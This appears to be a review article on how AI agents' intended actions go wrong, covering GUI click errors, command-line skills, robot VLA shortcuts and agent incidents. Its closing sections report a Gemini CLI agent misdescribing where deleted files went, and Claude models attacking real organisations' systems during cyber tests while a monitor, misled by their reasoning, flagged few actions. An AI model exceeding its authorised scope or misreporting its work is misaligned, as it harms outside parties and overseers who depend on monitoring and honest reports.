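| Crops, narrower search and recovery examples | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

Full screenshots reduced the first two kinds of failure and increased the other two. Choi and colleagues' explanation is that a full screenshot gives the agent useful context but also fills its input with irrelevant buttons and panels. To fix this, they store only the part of the screen where the earlier action took effect.

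The dissolve task illustrates this. Without memory, the agent opened the Slide menu at the top of the window and guessed at a submenu, which was the wrong route. With full screenshots, it correctly decided to click the Slide Transition icon on the right, but clicked at (1614, 489), about 280 pixels from the icon at (1888, 438). With a cropped image, it described the same target and clicked in the right place.

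The dissolve example suggests another reason for the rise in grounding errors. An agent that heads for the wrong menu can't make a grounding error by this definition, because it hasn't named the right target. Once memory leads it to the right icon, a bad click counts as a grounding error. Some of the increase from 27.5% to 36.1% could therefore come from agents getting further before they fail. This doesn't explain why hidden-operation failures also rose, so distraction probably contributes too.

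The last row gives another reason not to treat the labels as causes. Adding recovery examples and a narrower search to the crops more than halved visual misreadings, from 68.3% to 32.3%, but raised success by only 1.4 percentage points, so most of those tasks evidently had other problems.

### Which errors agents recover from

A missed click does little harm if the agent notices and tries again. Bu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) with GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 cases built from real mistakes that 12 agents made on OSWorld.

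Human experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. To run a case, the benchmark replays the recorded actions up to and including the error, then continues for a set number of steps, called the *depth*. The agent under test then takes over, with the earlier actions in its history as if they were its own. Bu and colleagues measured whether the agent recognized the error in its first response and whether it eventually completed the task.

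The table gives their 11 error types, with the average success rate after each. One mistake can belong to several types.

| Error | Times labelled | Success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the wrong text | 21 | 45.4 |
| Choosing the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1 |
| Taking an action that changes nothing | 68 | 42.6 |
| Missing the target or dragging inaccurately | 105 | 35.2 |
| Skipping a necessary step | 67 | 28.6 |
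| Using an unsuitable shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1 |
| Lacking knowledge of the application | 31 | 22.9 |
| Entering or selecting the wrong value | 36 | 22.8 |
| Misunderstanding the task | 23 | 16.7 |
| Working on the wrong file, column or slide | 40 | 12.7 |
| Failing to stop when the task is done or impossible | 13 | 11.1 |

Missing the target was the most common error, but agents recovered from it more often than from most others. A click on empty space usually leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent can see that something went wrong and has nothing to undo. Working on the wrong object is much more dangerous. If an agent is told to apply a dissolve to slide 1 but applies it to slide 2, it will still see the dissolve appear in the panel, and its later clicks can all be accurate.

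Recovery also gets harder the longer the agent continues after an error. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the best models in the test, completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the error and 33.5% when it took control five steps after. It recognized the error 65.4% of the time. The scores at depth 0 are harder to interpret because Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 both as the moment just after the error and as a correct history with no error.

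One comparison in the study isolates clicking unusually well. At depth 0, GPT 5.1 completed 23.4% of tasks alone and 55.8% when a small specialized model, Jedi-7B, predicted its clicks. It recognized errors about equally often either way (33.9% and 34.6%). Bu and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating planning from grounding. A simpler explanation is that GPT 5.1 was bad at predicting coordinates. If so, a newer model that predicts them well may not need a separate model for clicking.

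Training can also improve recovery, but how much depends on whose mistakes the model learns from. Bu and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 examples, a tenth of which involved noticing or correcting an error. The model succeeded in 11.5% of the benchmark's cases when that tenth came from people's mistakes, and in 19.5% when it came from agents' mistakes. People and agents apparently make different mistakes, so recordings of people using computers leave out much of what an agent needs to learn.

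### Replacing the click with a command

An agent can avoid missed clicks by controlling a program through text commands. It might run a command that adds a labelled shape to a diagram, for example, instead of finding an icon. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works better than clicking.

Screen-only and command-line agents attempted the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Each task had the same goal, starting state and final check for both kinds of agent. Screen-only agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents had to use *skills*, which are packaged commands for each application, and could not edit the files directly.

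The screen-only agents did better. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen, while the best command-line agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% when it used commands.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues classified 80 failures from the best agent of each kind. For the command-line agent, 93.8% came from skills that lacked a necessary function or did not work as documented. The screen-only agent failed to carry out a sequence of operations correctly in 61.3% of cases and failed to find the right control in the other 38.7%. Missed clicks had no category of their own, so these figures don't show how many failures they caused.

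Some of the command-line failures were obvious. One task was to relabel four objects in FreeCAD, a program for designing 3D parts. The skill tried to read the FreeCAD file as a different format and crashed, so the agent reported the task was impossible.

Others were silent. An agent asked to set Audacity's default sample format to 32-bit float found no skill for changing the audio editor's preferences. It guessed that the setting was `DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice`, but Audacity stores it as `Quality/DefaultSampleFormat`, with the value 524293. A person using the preferences window would choose "32-bit float" from a list, and the window would translate that choice into the number. An agent that bypasses the window has to do this itself.

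A third example is less clearly the agent's fault. The task was to add a sphere in FreeCAD and change its label to "Planet". The agent did this, but the object's internal name was also "Planet". The check required "Sphere", the name FreeCAD assigns to a sphere created through its menus. The instruction did not mention the internal name. Unless other software relied on that name, the user might well have been satisfied, and the check may have been too narrow.

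Missing functions explain much of the command-line agents' poor performance. The original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the test checkpoints. After Zhou and colleagues had a coding agent repair the skills until they covered every checkpoint, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. That is higher than the best screen-only result, but the coding agent could see what the tests would check, so ordinary users shouldn't expect such complete skills.

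Even then, the agent failed at almost a third of the tasks. The repaired skills could produce every result the tests required, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the agent choosing the wrong commands, combining them badly or giving them the wrong values. An agent that uses commands instead of clicks can't miss a button, but it still has to translate each step into a command, and it now depends on the skill's author having anticipated that step.

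More detailed instructions didn't help the screen-only agents much either. For 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the request to include the procedure, such as which menu to open and which key to press. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task, although it worked about a fifth faster. The added procedure should have helped far more if the model's main problem had been finding hidden controls. GPT-5.4-mini may have had that problem more often, but the larger model seems to struggle mainly with carrying out a long sequence without losing track.

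The experiment kept clicks and commands apart to allow a fair comparison, but a practical agent can combine them. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 478 skills for Windows applications. The skills can run as clicks, keystrokes or scripts, and each defines which values it accepts. A skill for slide transitions could, for instance, take a slide number and one name from a fixed list, so the agent would choose the word "Dissolve" instead of clicking a small picture next to "Fade". Of the example runs generated with the library, 76.4% succeeded, with rates from 50% on Amazon's website to 100% in Excel. Many skills still contain clicks, though, and a wrong slide number would pass as a valid value.

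## From words to robot movement

A mouse click needs only one point on the screen, whereas a robot arm must make a series of small movements. It can make them all smoothly and still reach for the wrong object. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are neural networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot movements. They often succeed at tasks they were trained on without connecting the instruction to the objects in view.

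### From an instruction to a chunk of movement

A VLA usually builds on a model that has already learned from images and text. It cuts each camera image into small patches and converts the patches and the words of the instruction into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers. Each token draws information from others, to varying degrees, through *attention*. Extra action tokens draw on the image and the instruction, and the model turns them into a short sequence of movements, or *chunk*.

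Many VLAs produce the chunk by *flow matching*. As *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes, the model starts from random noise and gradually transforms it into future actions. If A(τ) is the chunk at stage τ, with pure noise at τ = 0 and finished movements at τ = 1, each step has the form

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δv

Here δ is the step size and v is the *velocity* the network predicts. Velocity here means the rate at which the numbers in the chunk change, not the speed of the arm.

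To train the network, developers mix a movement from a demonstration with noise and have the network predict the difference between the two. Suppose one number in the chunk sets how far the hand moves left. If the demonstration has 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the correct velocity v is 1.0, and ten steps of size 0.1 take the number from −0.4 to 0.6. When the robot is in use, there is no demonstration, so the network has to predict v from the images, the instruction and the unfinished chunk. The initial noise doesn't depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only by changing v.

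The robot then carries out some of the chunk, takes new images and generates another. For example, in one common test setup, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts ten actions at a time, and the robot carries out five before taking new images.

Other designs separate planning from control. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes Hi Robot, in which one model breaks a request into short instructions and passes them to a separate controller. π0.5 can do both jobs itself, writing a subtask such as "pick up the plate" before it generates the movements. A planner can also send *waypoints*, which are positions the arm should pass through. Planners usually run less often than controllers, so a subtask or waypoint may be out of date by the time the controller uses it.

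An experimenter can compare the coordinates a computer-use agent outputs with the agent's description of its target. A single vision-language-action model (VLA) that goes straight from a sentence to movements leaves no such record, so researchers change the scene or the instruction and see where the arm goes.

### Succeeding without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a VLA, one trained with instructions and one without. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the version trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the other 44.6%.

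This was possible because the scene usually gave the task away. If every training scene with a can and an open drawer comes with the same instruction, a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the instruction can contribute:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left-hand side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image provides. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If the image always predicts the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too, and the model can fit its training data without using the instruction.

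The team repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a popular benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four sets of tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions (%) | Trained without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task. In Goal, ten tasks share the same scene, so a bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove. Without instructions, the model did about as well on Goal as if it had performed the same task every time. If the benchmark had left out Goal, this model would have averaged 91.9%, close to the 96.2% of the version with instructions.

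These results are strong evidence that many benchmarks can't detect whether a model uses the instruction. They are weaker evidence that models trained with instructions ignore them, because the version with instructions could not have scored 97.4% on Goal without using them. Lian and colleagues also trained on recordings of real robots and tested in an unfamiliar-looking simulator. The version without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for their standard model, so instructions seem to have mattered there too. Their remedy trains the action tokens to carry information about the instruction that the image doesn't provide, and it raised the standard model's success rate to 66.5%.

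### Two shortcuts

A model that uses the instruction may still not use it to find the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* with six VLAs trained on LIBERO. The tasks were to pick up a named grocery item, such as a can of soup, and put it in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of scoring the whole task, and counted a *reach* if it closed on the requested object.

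The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position almost every time and never reached the object. When asked for the soup, for example, the arm might grasp the butter that had taken its place.

The arm may go to the old place either because the scene looks familiar or because the word "soup" has become associated with that place. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. They made sure this object was not in its usual training position, so the arm could go to three different places: the object itself, the place where that object had stood in training, or the place where the arm normally went in this scene.

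| Model | Object moved: closed at its old place (%) | Object moved: reached it (%) | New request: went to the scene's usual target (%) | New request: went to the object's training place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

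OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA took what Zhang and colleagues call the *scene shortcut*, moving the arm to the scene's usual target whatever the instruction was. The three π models took the *instruction shortcut*, in which the instruction changes where the arm goes but sends it to a memorised place instead of to the object. The two shortcuts look identical in the first test, and both look like correct behaviour as long as nobody moves anything.

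*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) offers a partial explanation of the scene shortcut. It reports that in the network's early layers, visual cues associated with a task pull the model's developing action towards the shortcut. Models differ in whether later layers correct the action to match the instruction.

### Finding the object without reaching for it

π0.5 was the only model that sometimes reached the moved object, so Zhang and colleagues examined whether it had located the object even when the arm went elsewhere. They measured how much attention the tokens for the object's name paid to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention to the object averaged 6.4 times the image average. In π0 it was slightly below the average.

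High attention doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The next experiment therefore blocked attention between selected groups of tokens, to see how each route from instruction to action affected the arm:

- In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens draw on the instruction, and action tokens then draw on the image tokens.
- In the *direct pathway*, action tokens draw on the instruction without going through the image.

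The images and the instruction stayed the same throughout. The table shows the results for π0.5 over 200 attempts with the object moved.

| Pathway blocked | Reached the object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated every reach, so the model had been making some use of the object's location to move the arm. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches, so one part of the model was directing the arm to the object while another was directing it back to the old place.

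The count of reaches is conservative. In two of the five tasks, the object's new position was also another object's position in training, so a reach there might have been a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues did not count those reaches. This is why the model could complete more tasks than it had counted reaches, and why all 64 counted reaches came from only 120 of the attempts.

In familiar scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with its direct pathway blocked. When the soup is in its usual place, locating it and moving to a memorized position produce the same movement, so the demonstrations don't train the model to do one rather than the other.

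Another experiment tested whether the direct pathway carries remembered places. After the soup was moved, the arm went to its old place in 29 of 50 attempts. When the action tokens received the instruction for a different object and the image tokens still received the soup instruction, the arm went there nine times, and the number of reaches rose from 21 to 41. In a similar test with orange juice, the arm went to the other object's training place in 16 of 50 attempts with the substituted instruction and never without it.

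The pathways aren't perfectly separated. The instruction tokens already contain some information from the image when the action tokens draw on them, and the image tokens may carry some of the shortcut. Even with both pathways blocked, the arm closed at the old place 86 times. All the experiments were in simulation with one robot arm.

In π0, neither block produced any reaches, which fits the finding that its attention did not follow the object. So two models can return to the same wrong place for different reasons, and only one has the right answer available internally.

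### Correcting the velocity

The masks suggest a correction that needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, the network predicts the velocity three times: normally, with the grounding pathway blocked, and with the direct pathway blocked. Subtracting each blocked prediction from the normal one gives the effect of that pathway:

v_g = v − v(grounding blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct blocked)

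The corrected velocity is

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Zhang and colleagues set a = 5 and b = 1. Since v − v_d is the velocity with the direct pathway blocked, these values remove the direct pathway's effect and add five times the grounding effect. For this correction, they block only the link between the object names and the main camera's image, because they had seen attention follow the object there. The correction does not change the gripper's open-or-close signal.

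In 500 attempts across all ten tasks of this type, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Some of the test cases were also used to choose the weights. On cases that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those, completed tasks rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, so the improvement is real but probably smaller than the results on all ten tasks suggest. The extra predictions make each decision take about one and a half times as long.

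The correction can only amplify grounding already present in the model. It raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but brought no improvement for the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right bottle. Distance from the training positions also matters. In a separate set of scenes with objects more than 30 centimetres from those positions, the correction raised reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing the model's own grounding effect with a push towards the object's true position raised them to 81%.

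### Instructions that retrieve trajectories

Chen, Hou and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (September 2026) by watching what robots did when they failed. They gave π0.5 altered instructions or scenes in 381 attempts, and a person labelled each result. In 52% of attempts, the robot repeated the task it had learned in that scene, and in another 15% it performed a different task it had learned in training. In 27%, it followed the change at least approximately, and only 4% were incoherent.

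For example, when asked to put a plate rather than a bowl on a cabinet, the robot could pick up the bowl and place it neatly. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, changing several parts of an instruction at once made the robot perform some other familiar task in 21 of 30 attempts. These switches suggest that the robot was not ignoring language, since it would then have kept repeating the task for that scene.

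Chen and colleagues trace this to the training objective. When several demonstrations fit the same input, flow matching learns an average of them. If everyone who demonstrated "pick up the soup" made nearly the same movement, the network can get a low error by linking the sentence to that movement, without learning how the movement should depend on the soup's position. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help, as success on moved objects was about the same or lower with all of the original data as with a quarter of it.

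The robot used its cameras to adjust its movement but not to choose its target. In nine attempts, the team swapped the named object with another one and then moved that other object 10 centimetres. Every time, the robot went to the wrong object's new position and picked it up, so it wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues observed that the action tokens attended less to an object the further it was from the gripper.

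As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements. On a real robot arm, they compared a model trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout with a model trained on 400 spread across four layouts. With objects in new positions, the first model succeeded in three of 40 attempts. The second, which also trained on matching demonstrations from different layouts together, succeeded in 35.

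The new scenes have to look different from the original ones as well as require different movements. In one simulated version, mirroring the scene front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the model couldn't distinguish scenes that required different movements. Its success rate on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The study also found a case where the instruction was lost before it reached the model. LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, changes the instruction in some tests, but its published code took the instruction from the file name, which still contained the original. The robot therefore received the old request but was scored on the new one. Chen and colleagues corrected this before running their tests. On one set of these tasks, a scripted controller given the corrected instruction and the objects' exact positions succeeded in 90 of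 100 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. This suggests that the benchmark did not cause most of the remaining failures.

Instructions may have even less influence over how a robot moves. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that current VLAs consistently struggle to follow instructions about how to do a task, as distinct from what task to do. It suggests that language may serve mainly to identify the task. If so, adding "by the handle" to a request might not change how the robot grips the object.

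### When the image overrides the instruction

In the π models, the instruction had too much direct influence. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) found that it had too little in a small VLA they had trained on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They kept the instruction and the robot's position fixed, changed only the image, and checked whether the predicted movement went in the stated direction. They tested 100 cases in each condition.

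| Image | Movements in the stated direction (%) |
|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98 |
| None | 63 |
| An unrelated one from the same scene | 66 |
| One recorded during the opposite movement | 35 |

Random choices would score 50%. With a conflicting image, the model moved in the wrong direction about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruction was unambiguous and needed no information from the camera.

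The missing-image result is weaker evidence, because the model had never trained without images and might have failed for that reason alone. The conflicting image looked like the training images, so that result more strongly suggests that the model had learned to infer the direction of movement from the picture.

Lin and colleagues respond by training partly on short instructions and movements without images. Their best version succeeded in 83.3% of real-world tasks, 45 percentage points more than a model without robot pretraining. That model also lacked the ordinary pretraining data that the best version used, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the image-free data.

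### Which input wins

According to these studies, success on familiar tasks is poor evidence that a robot has combined the instruction with the scene. Their findings differ on which input dominates, probably because this varies between models. Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs that had all trained on LIBERO, yet three followed the scene and three followed the instruction.

Strengthening the effect of language on a model should help if the model ignores the request, but it can backfire if the words themselves send the arm to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that amplifies the effect of the whole instruction on π0.5. The arm then reached for the moved soup in five of 50 attempts, down from 21, and in most of the others the gripper closed on the butter in the soup's old place.

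Chen et al. and Zhang et al. both found that instructions trigger familiar movements in π0.5. Chen et al. attribute this mainly to a lack of training examples that would teach the model to choose a movement based on the scene. Zhang et al. emphasize a different cause, showing that the model has partly learned to do this anyway but that another pathway overrides what it learned. Chen et al.'s experiments on the model's internal state could not have revealed this because they replaced the information from the image and the instruction together.

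The two explanations are compatible, and so far the two remedies have had similar effects on the published π0.5. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped objects, the velocity correction raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, and retraining the whole model on the new demonstrations raised it from 18.2% to 40.8%. A different training recipe, which left the language model's weights unchanged, reached 70.8% with the new demonstrations and 38.3% without them. Better training can therefore probably raise success more than the correction alone.

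### When the controller can bypass the plan

A controller that receives the images and the original instruction along with an explicit plan may not need the plan. Having the planner identify the target, so that the controller only has to go there, may therefore not solve the problem.

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 to test this. The planner wrote a list of waypoints, each with a target position, an open or closed gripper and a duration, and the controller generated the movements between them. To see whether the controller used the positions, they replaced every target position with the arm's current one, so that following the waypoints would keep the arm where it was.

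The robot completed 91.0% of LIBERO's Long tasks with the real plan, and erasing the planned positions did not lower that rate. Erasing them changed the controller's movements only 0.6% as much as starting from different random noise did. Swapping the camera image changed the movements 2.81 times as much as the noise did, and swapping the instruction changed them 1.58 times as much. The controller was evidently using the images and the instruction and ignoring the planned positions.

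Although the task usually succeeded, this counts as lost intent under the definition because the controller did not do what the plan required. Someone who approved the waypoints before the robot moved would have been checking something that had almost no influence on where the arm went.

Xie and colleagues tried to fix this by feeding the target position into every layer of the controller, but success fell to 15%. In training, the distance from the arm to the next waypoint is almost exactly the sum of the movements the controller is learning to predict, so the controller learned to rely on the target position and made little use of the cameras. As a result, it could not correct small errors.

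A more restricted version worked better. It uses the extra route only in the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. During training, it also adds noise to the target position and sometimes removes the position, so the controller has to keep using the images.

| How the controller receives the target | Success (%) | Success with positions erased (%) | Response to a changed image, relative to the original (%) |
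|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 91.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Fed into every layer | 15 | about 1 | 27 |
| Fed in with restrictions | 96.2 | 88.8 | 82 |

The plan now makes a difference, but the controller can still complete most of these tasks without the plan's positions. That is unsurprising, since the tasks were familiar and the images and instruction were enough to identify them. Xie and colleagues did not repeat the erasure test with moved objects, where bypassing a correct plan could do more harm. They also trained each version only once. On a real two-armed robot, the restricted version succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts and the original in 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

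Plans matter much more when the controller can't bypass them. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) replaced the VLA with a scripted controller that performed almost perfectly when it received the right command and did nothing when it couldn't parse the command. With a full planning system, the controller succeeded at about 95% of a set of long tasks. Removing parts of the planner, such as its memory, could reduce the success rate to almost zero.

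A controller may also try to follow the plan but misinterpret it. In an example from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), the planner correctly issued the command "grasp the screw", but the controller didn't recognize the screw and picked up something else each time. The paper suggests that a command that described the movement, such as "move up and left", would probably have worked, because the controller wouldn't have needed to recognize the screw.

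One reason for such mismatches is that developers often train the planner's language and the controller's movements separately. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, point out that success rates don't measure whether the two agree. A robot can announce one subtask, carry out another and still be counted as successful if it finishes the job. The researchers train a model to score how well a written subtask matches the accompanying movement.

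## From a command to its effect

An agent can issue exactly the command it intended and still get the wrong result, because a command's effect depends on the state of the computer or website that receives it. The agent knows that state only from earlier observations and from what people have told it. If it assumes the wrong state, the command may not have the effect it expects. Often the wrong assumption makes no difference to what the command does. When it does, better planning or more accurate clicking won't help unless the agent also corrects the assumption.

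### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was using Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through text commands. According to Slashdot, Gupta asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", then couldn't find the folder on the desktop.

The obvious way to do this is to create the folder and then move each file into it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the command to create the folder failed and that the agent carried on as if the folder existed. According to Gupta's analysis, which the database summarizes, the damage came from how Windows handles the `move` command. Windows puts the file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, but treats the destination as a new name for the file if nothing has that name.

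The table follows the commands in order, with invented file names.

| Command | What the agent expected | What happened, on Gupta's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Create "anuraag_xyz project" | An empty folder | No folder |
| Move a.txt there | a.txt is in the folder | a.txt is now a file called "anuraag_xyz project" |
| Move b.txt there | Both files are in the folder | b.txt takes that name and overwrites a.txt |
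| Move c.txt there | All three files are in the folder | c.txt takes that name and overwrites b.txt |
| Move everything back | The files return | There is no folder to move them from, and only c.txt survives |

Each `move` probably counted as a success, because the command also renames files. An agent that looked only for error messages would have found nothing wrong with the moves. If the first command reported its failure, running the moves only after it reported success would have prevented the loss. If it failed silently, the agent would have needed to check whether the folder existed.

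The failure may not have been silent. In the closing message quoted in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted as anuraag2601, the agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to "an unknown location". The first statement is a guess, and the second conflicts with Gupta's analysis that most of the files no longer existed anywhere. Gupta's version is more convincing because it explains why one file survived, though it assumes that Windows overwrote the files without the confirmation it normally requests when a person types the command.

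The agent also wrote that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project's directory. Gupta's search of the desktop suggests that the new folder was supposed to be outside that directory. If so, the agent had permission to send files to a place it could not inspect.

### The screen can change before the click

An agent that works from screenshots always acts on a slightly outdated picture, because the model needs time to choose where to click. Before the click arrives, the page may finish loading and move a button further down, or a dialog may open over it. Typed text can also end up in the wrong field, because it goes to whichever field has keyboard focus when the keystrokes arrive.

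If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate λ, the chance that at least one falls in a gap of length Δ is

P = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose a relevant change happens once every ten minutes and the gap is three seconds. The chance that a change falls in the gap is about 0.5% for a single click, but the chance of this happening at least once in a task of 300 clicks is 78%. Real changes are less random than this. The agent's own clicks make pages load and dialogs open, so the risk is probably highest just after its last action.

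In *TACTILE*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) timed one part of the gap. In a recorded run, an agent scheduled a Zoom meeting using a list of the elements in the application's window. Reading the list took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds each time, before the model began choosing an action. The list grew to 468 elements when the date picker was open. The paper names stale observations as one cause of failed steps but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

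One remedy is to take a second screenshot just before the click and cancel the click if the area around the target has changed. The screen can still change after the second screenshot, but there is less time for that to happen.

The agent can also refer to the object instead of its position. If it asks the operating system to press the "Save" button, the command reaches the button even if the button has moved 40 pixels. But many dialogs have an "OK" button, so a command that names the button can still reach the wrong one if a new dialog has opened.

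### What a screenshot leaves out

Even an up-to-date screenshot may not show the agent enough to predict what a click will do. The agent may see the word "Send" but be unable to tell whether it belongs to a button, whether that button is enabled, or which field will receive the next keystrokes. Disabled buttons are often grey, but some enabled buttons are too, so the agent can't rely on colour to tell them apart.

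Many applications already supply this information to screen readers for blind users, through *accessibility interfaces*. These describe each element's role, name and state, and the actions it supports. *TACTILE* presents a tool layer, also called Tactile, that passes this information to agents. Its main idea is to separate three decisions that a click at coordinates combines:

- which object the agent means, such as the enabled "Send" button;
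- which command to use on it, such as a built-in press action, a keystroke or a mouse click;
- what evidence would confirm success, such as the dialog closing or a new message appearing in the list.

If an application doesn't describe an element well, Tactile looks for text in the screenshot. If that fails too, the agent relies on the image alone. Tactile also converts all positions to one coordinate system. On a high-resolution Mac display, the screenshot may have two pixels for every unit the mouse uses, so a button at (1200, 800) in the image is at (600, 400) for the mouse. An agent that mixes up the two systems can locate the button correctly in the screenshot but click in the wrong place.

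After an action that should change something, Tactile checks the application again. If the evidence of a change is weak, it records the result as uncertain instead of counting the step as a success. The record also helps a developer work out later what went wrong. The right object may never have appeared in the list, the agent may have chosen the right object but used an unsuitable command, or the command may have worked without anything confirming it.

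On a set of Mac tasks, Tactile raised the success rate of OpenAI's agent Codex from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about 10 percentage points where applications described their controls well and under 6 where they didn't, as expected if the extra information was responsible. But the experiment added the whole layer at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better targeting and how much from checking the result.

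A second comparison covers four agents but is weaker evidence. For each task, the score "with Tactile" is the best of three results, one of which is the baseline result without Tactile. So that score can't be lower than the baseline, and some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

Accessibility information can be wrong or out of date, and some controls list actions that do nothing. Liu and colleagues also point out that some applications give no reliable feedback. The agent then can't tell a failed command from one that is still running.

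### Told it was a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models made a broader error than the Gemini agent, which was wrong about only one folder. They misjudged where all their actions were taking effect, or at least wrote as if they had.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine and has to retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

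| Model | What it took the systems to be | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | A replica of the internet, with other competitors' targets | It broke into unrelated organizations' systems | It recognized a real company and stopped |
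| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | It downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |

The internal research model's problem began with an outdated assumption. It was attacking its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down at its configured 24-hour limit. The model then searched for its target and reached the public internet.

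Opus 4.7 made a different error in four runs. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Since it could reach the company's website from the test network, it assumed the site was part of the exercise.

Anthropic didn't notice any of this at the time. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced the first three cases. That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, while collecting material in August for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

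One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. In a later test, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as honest mistakes, saying the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

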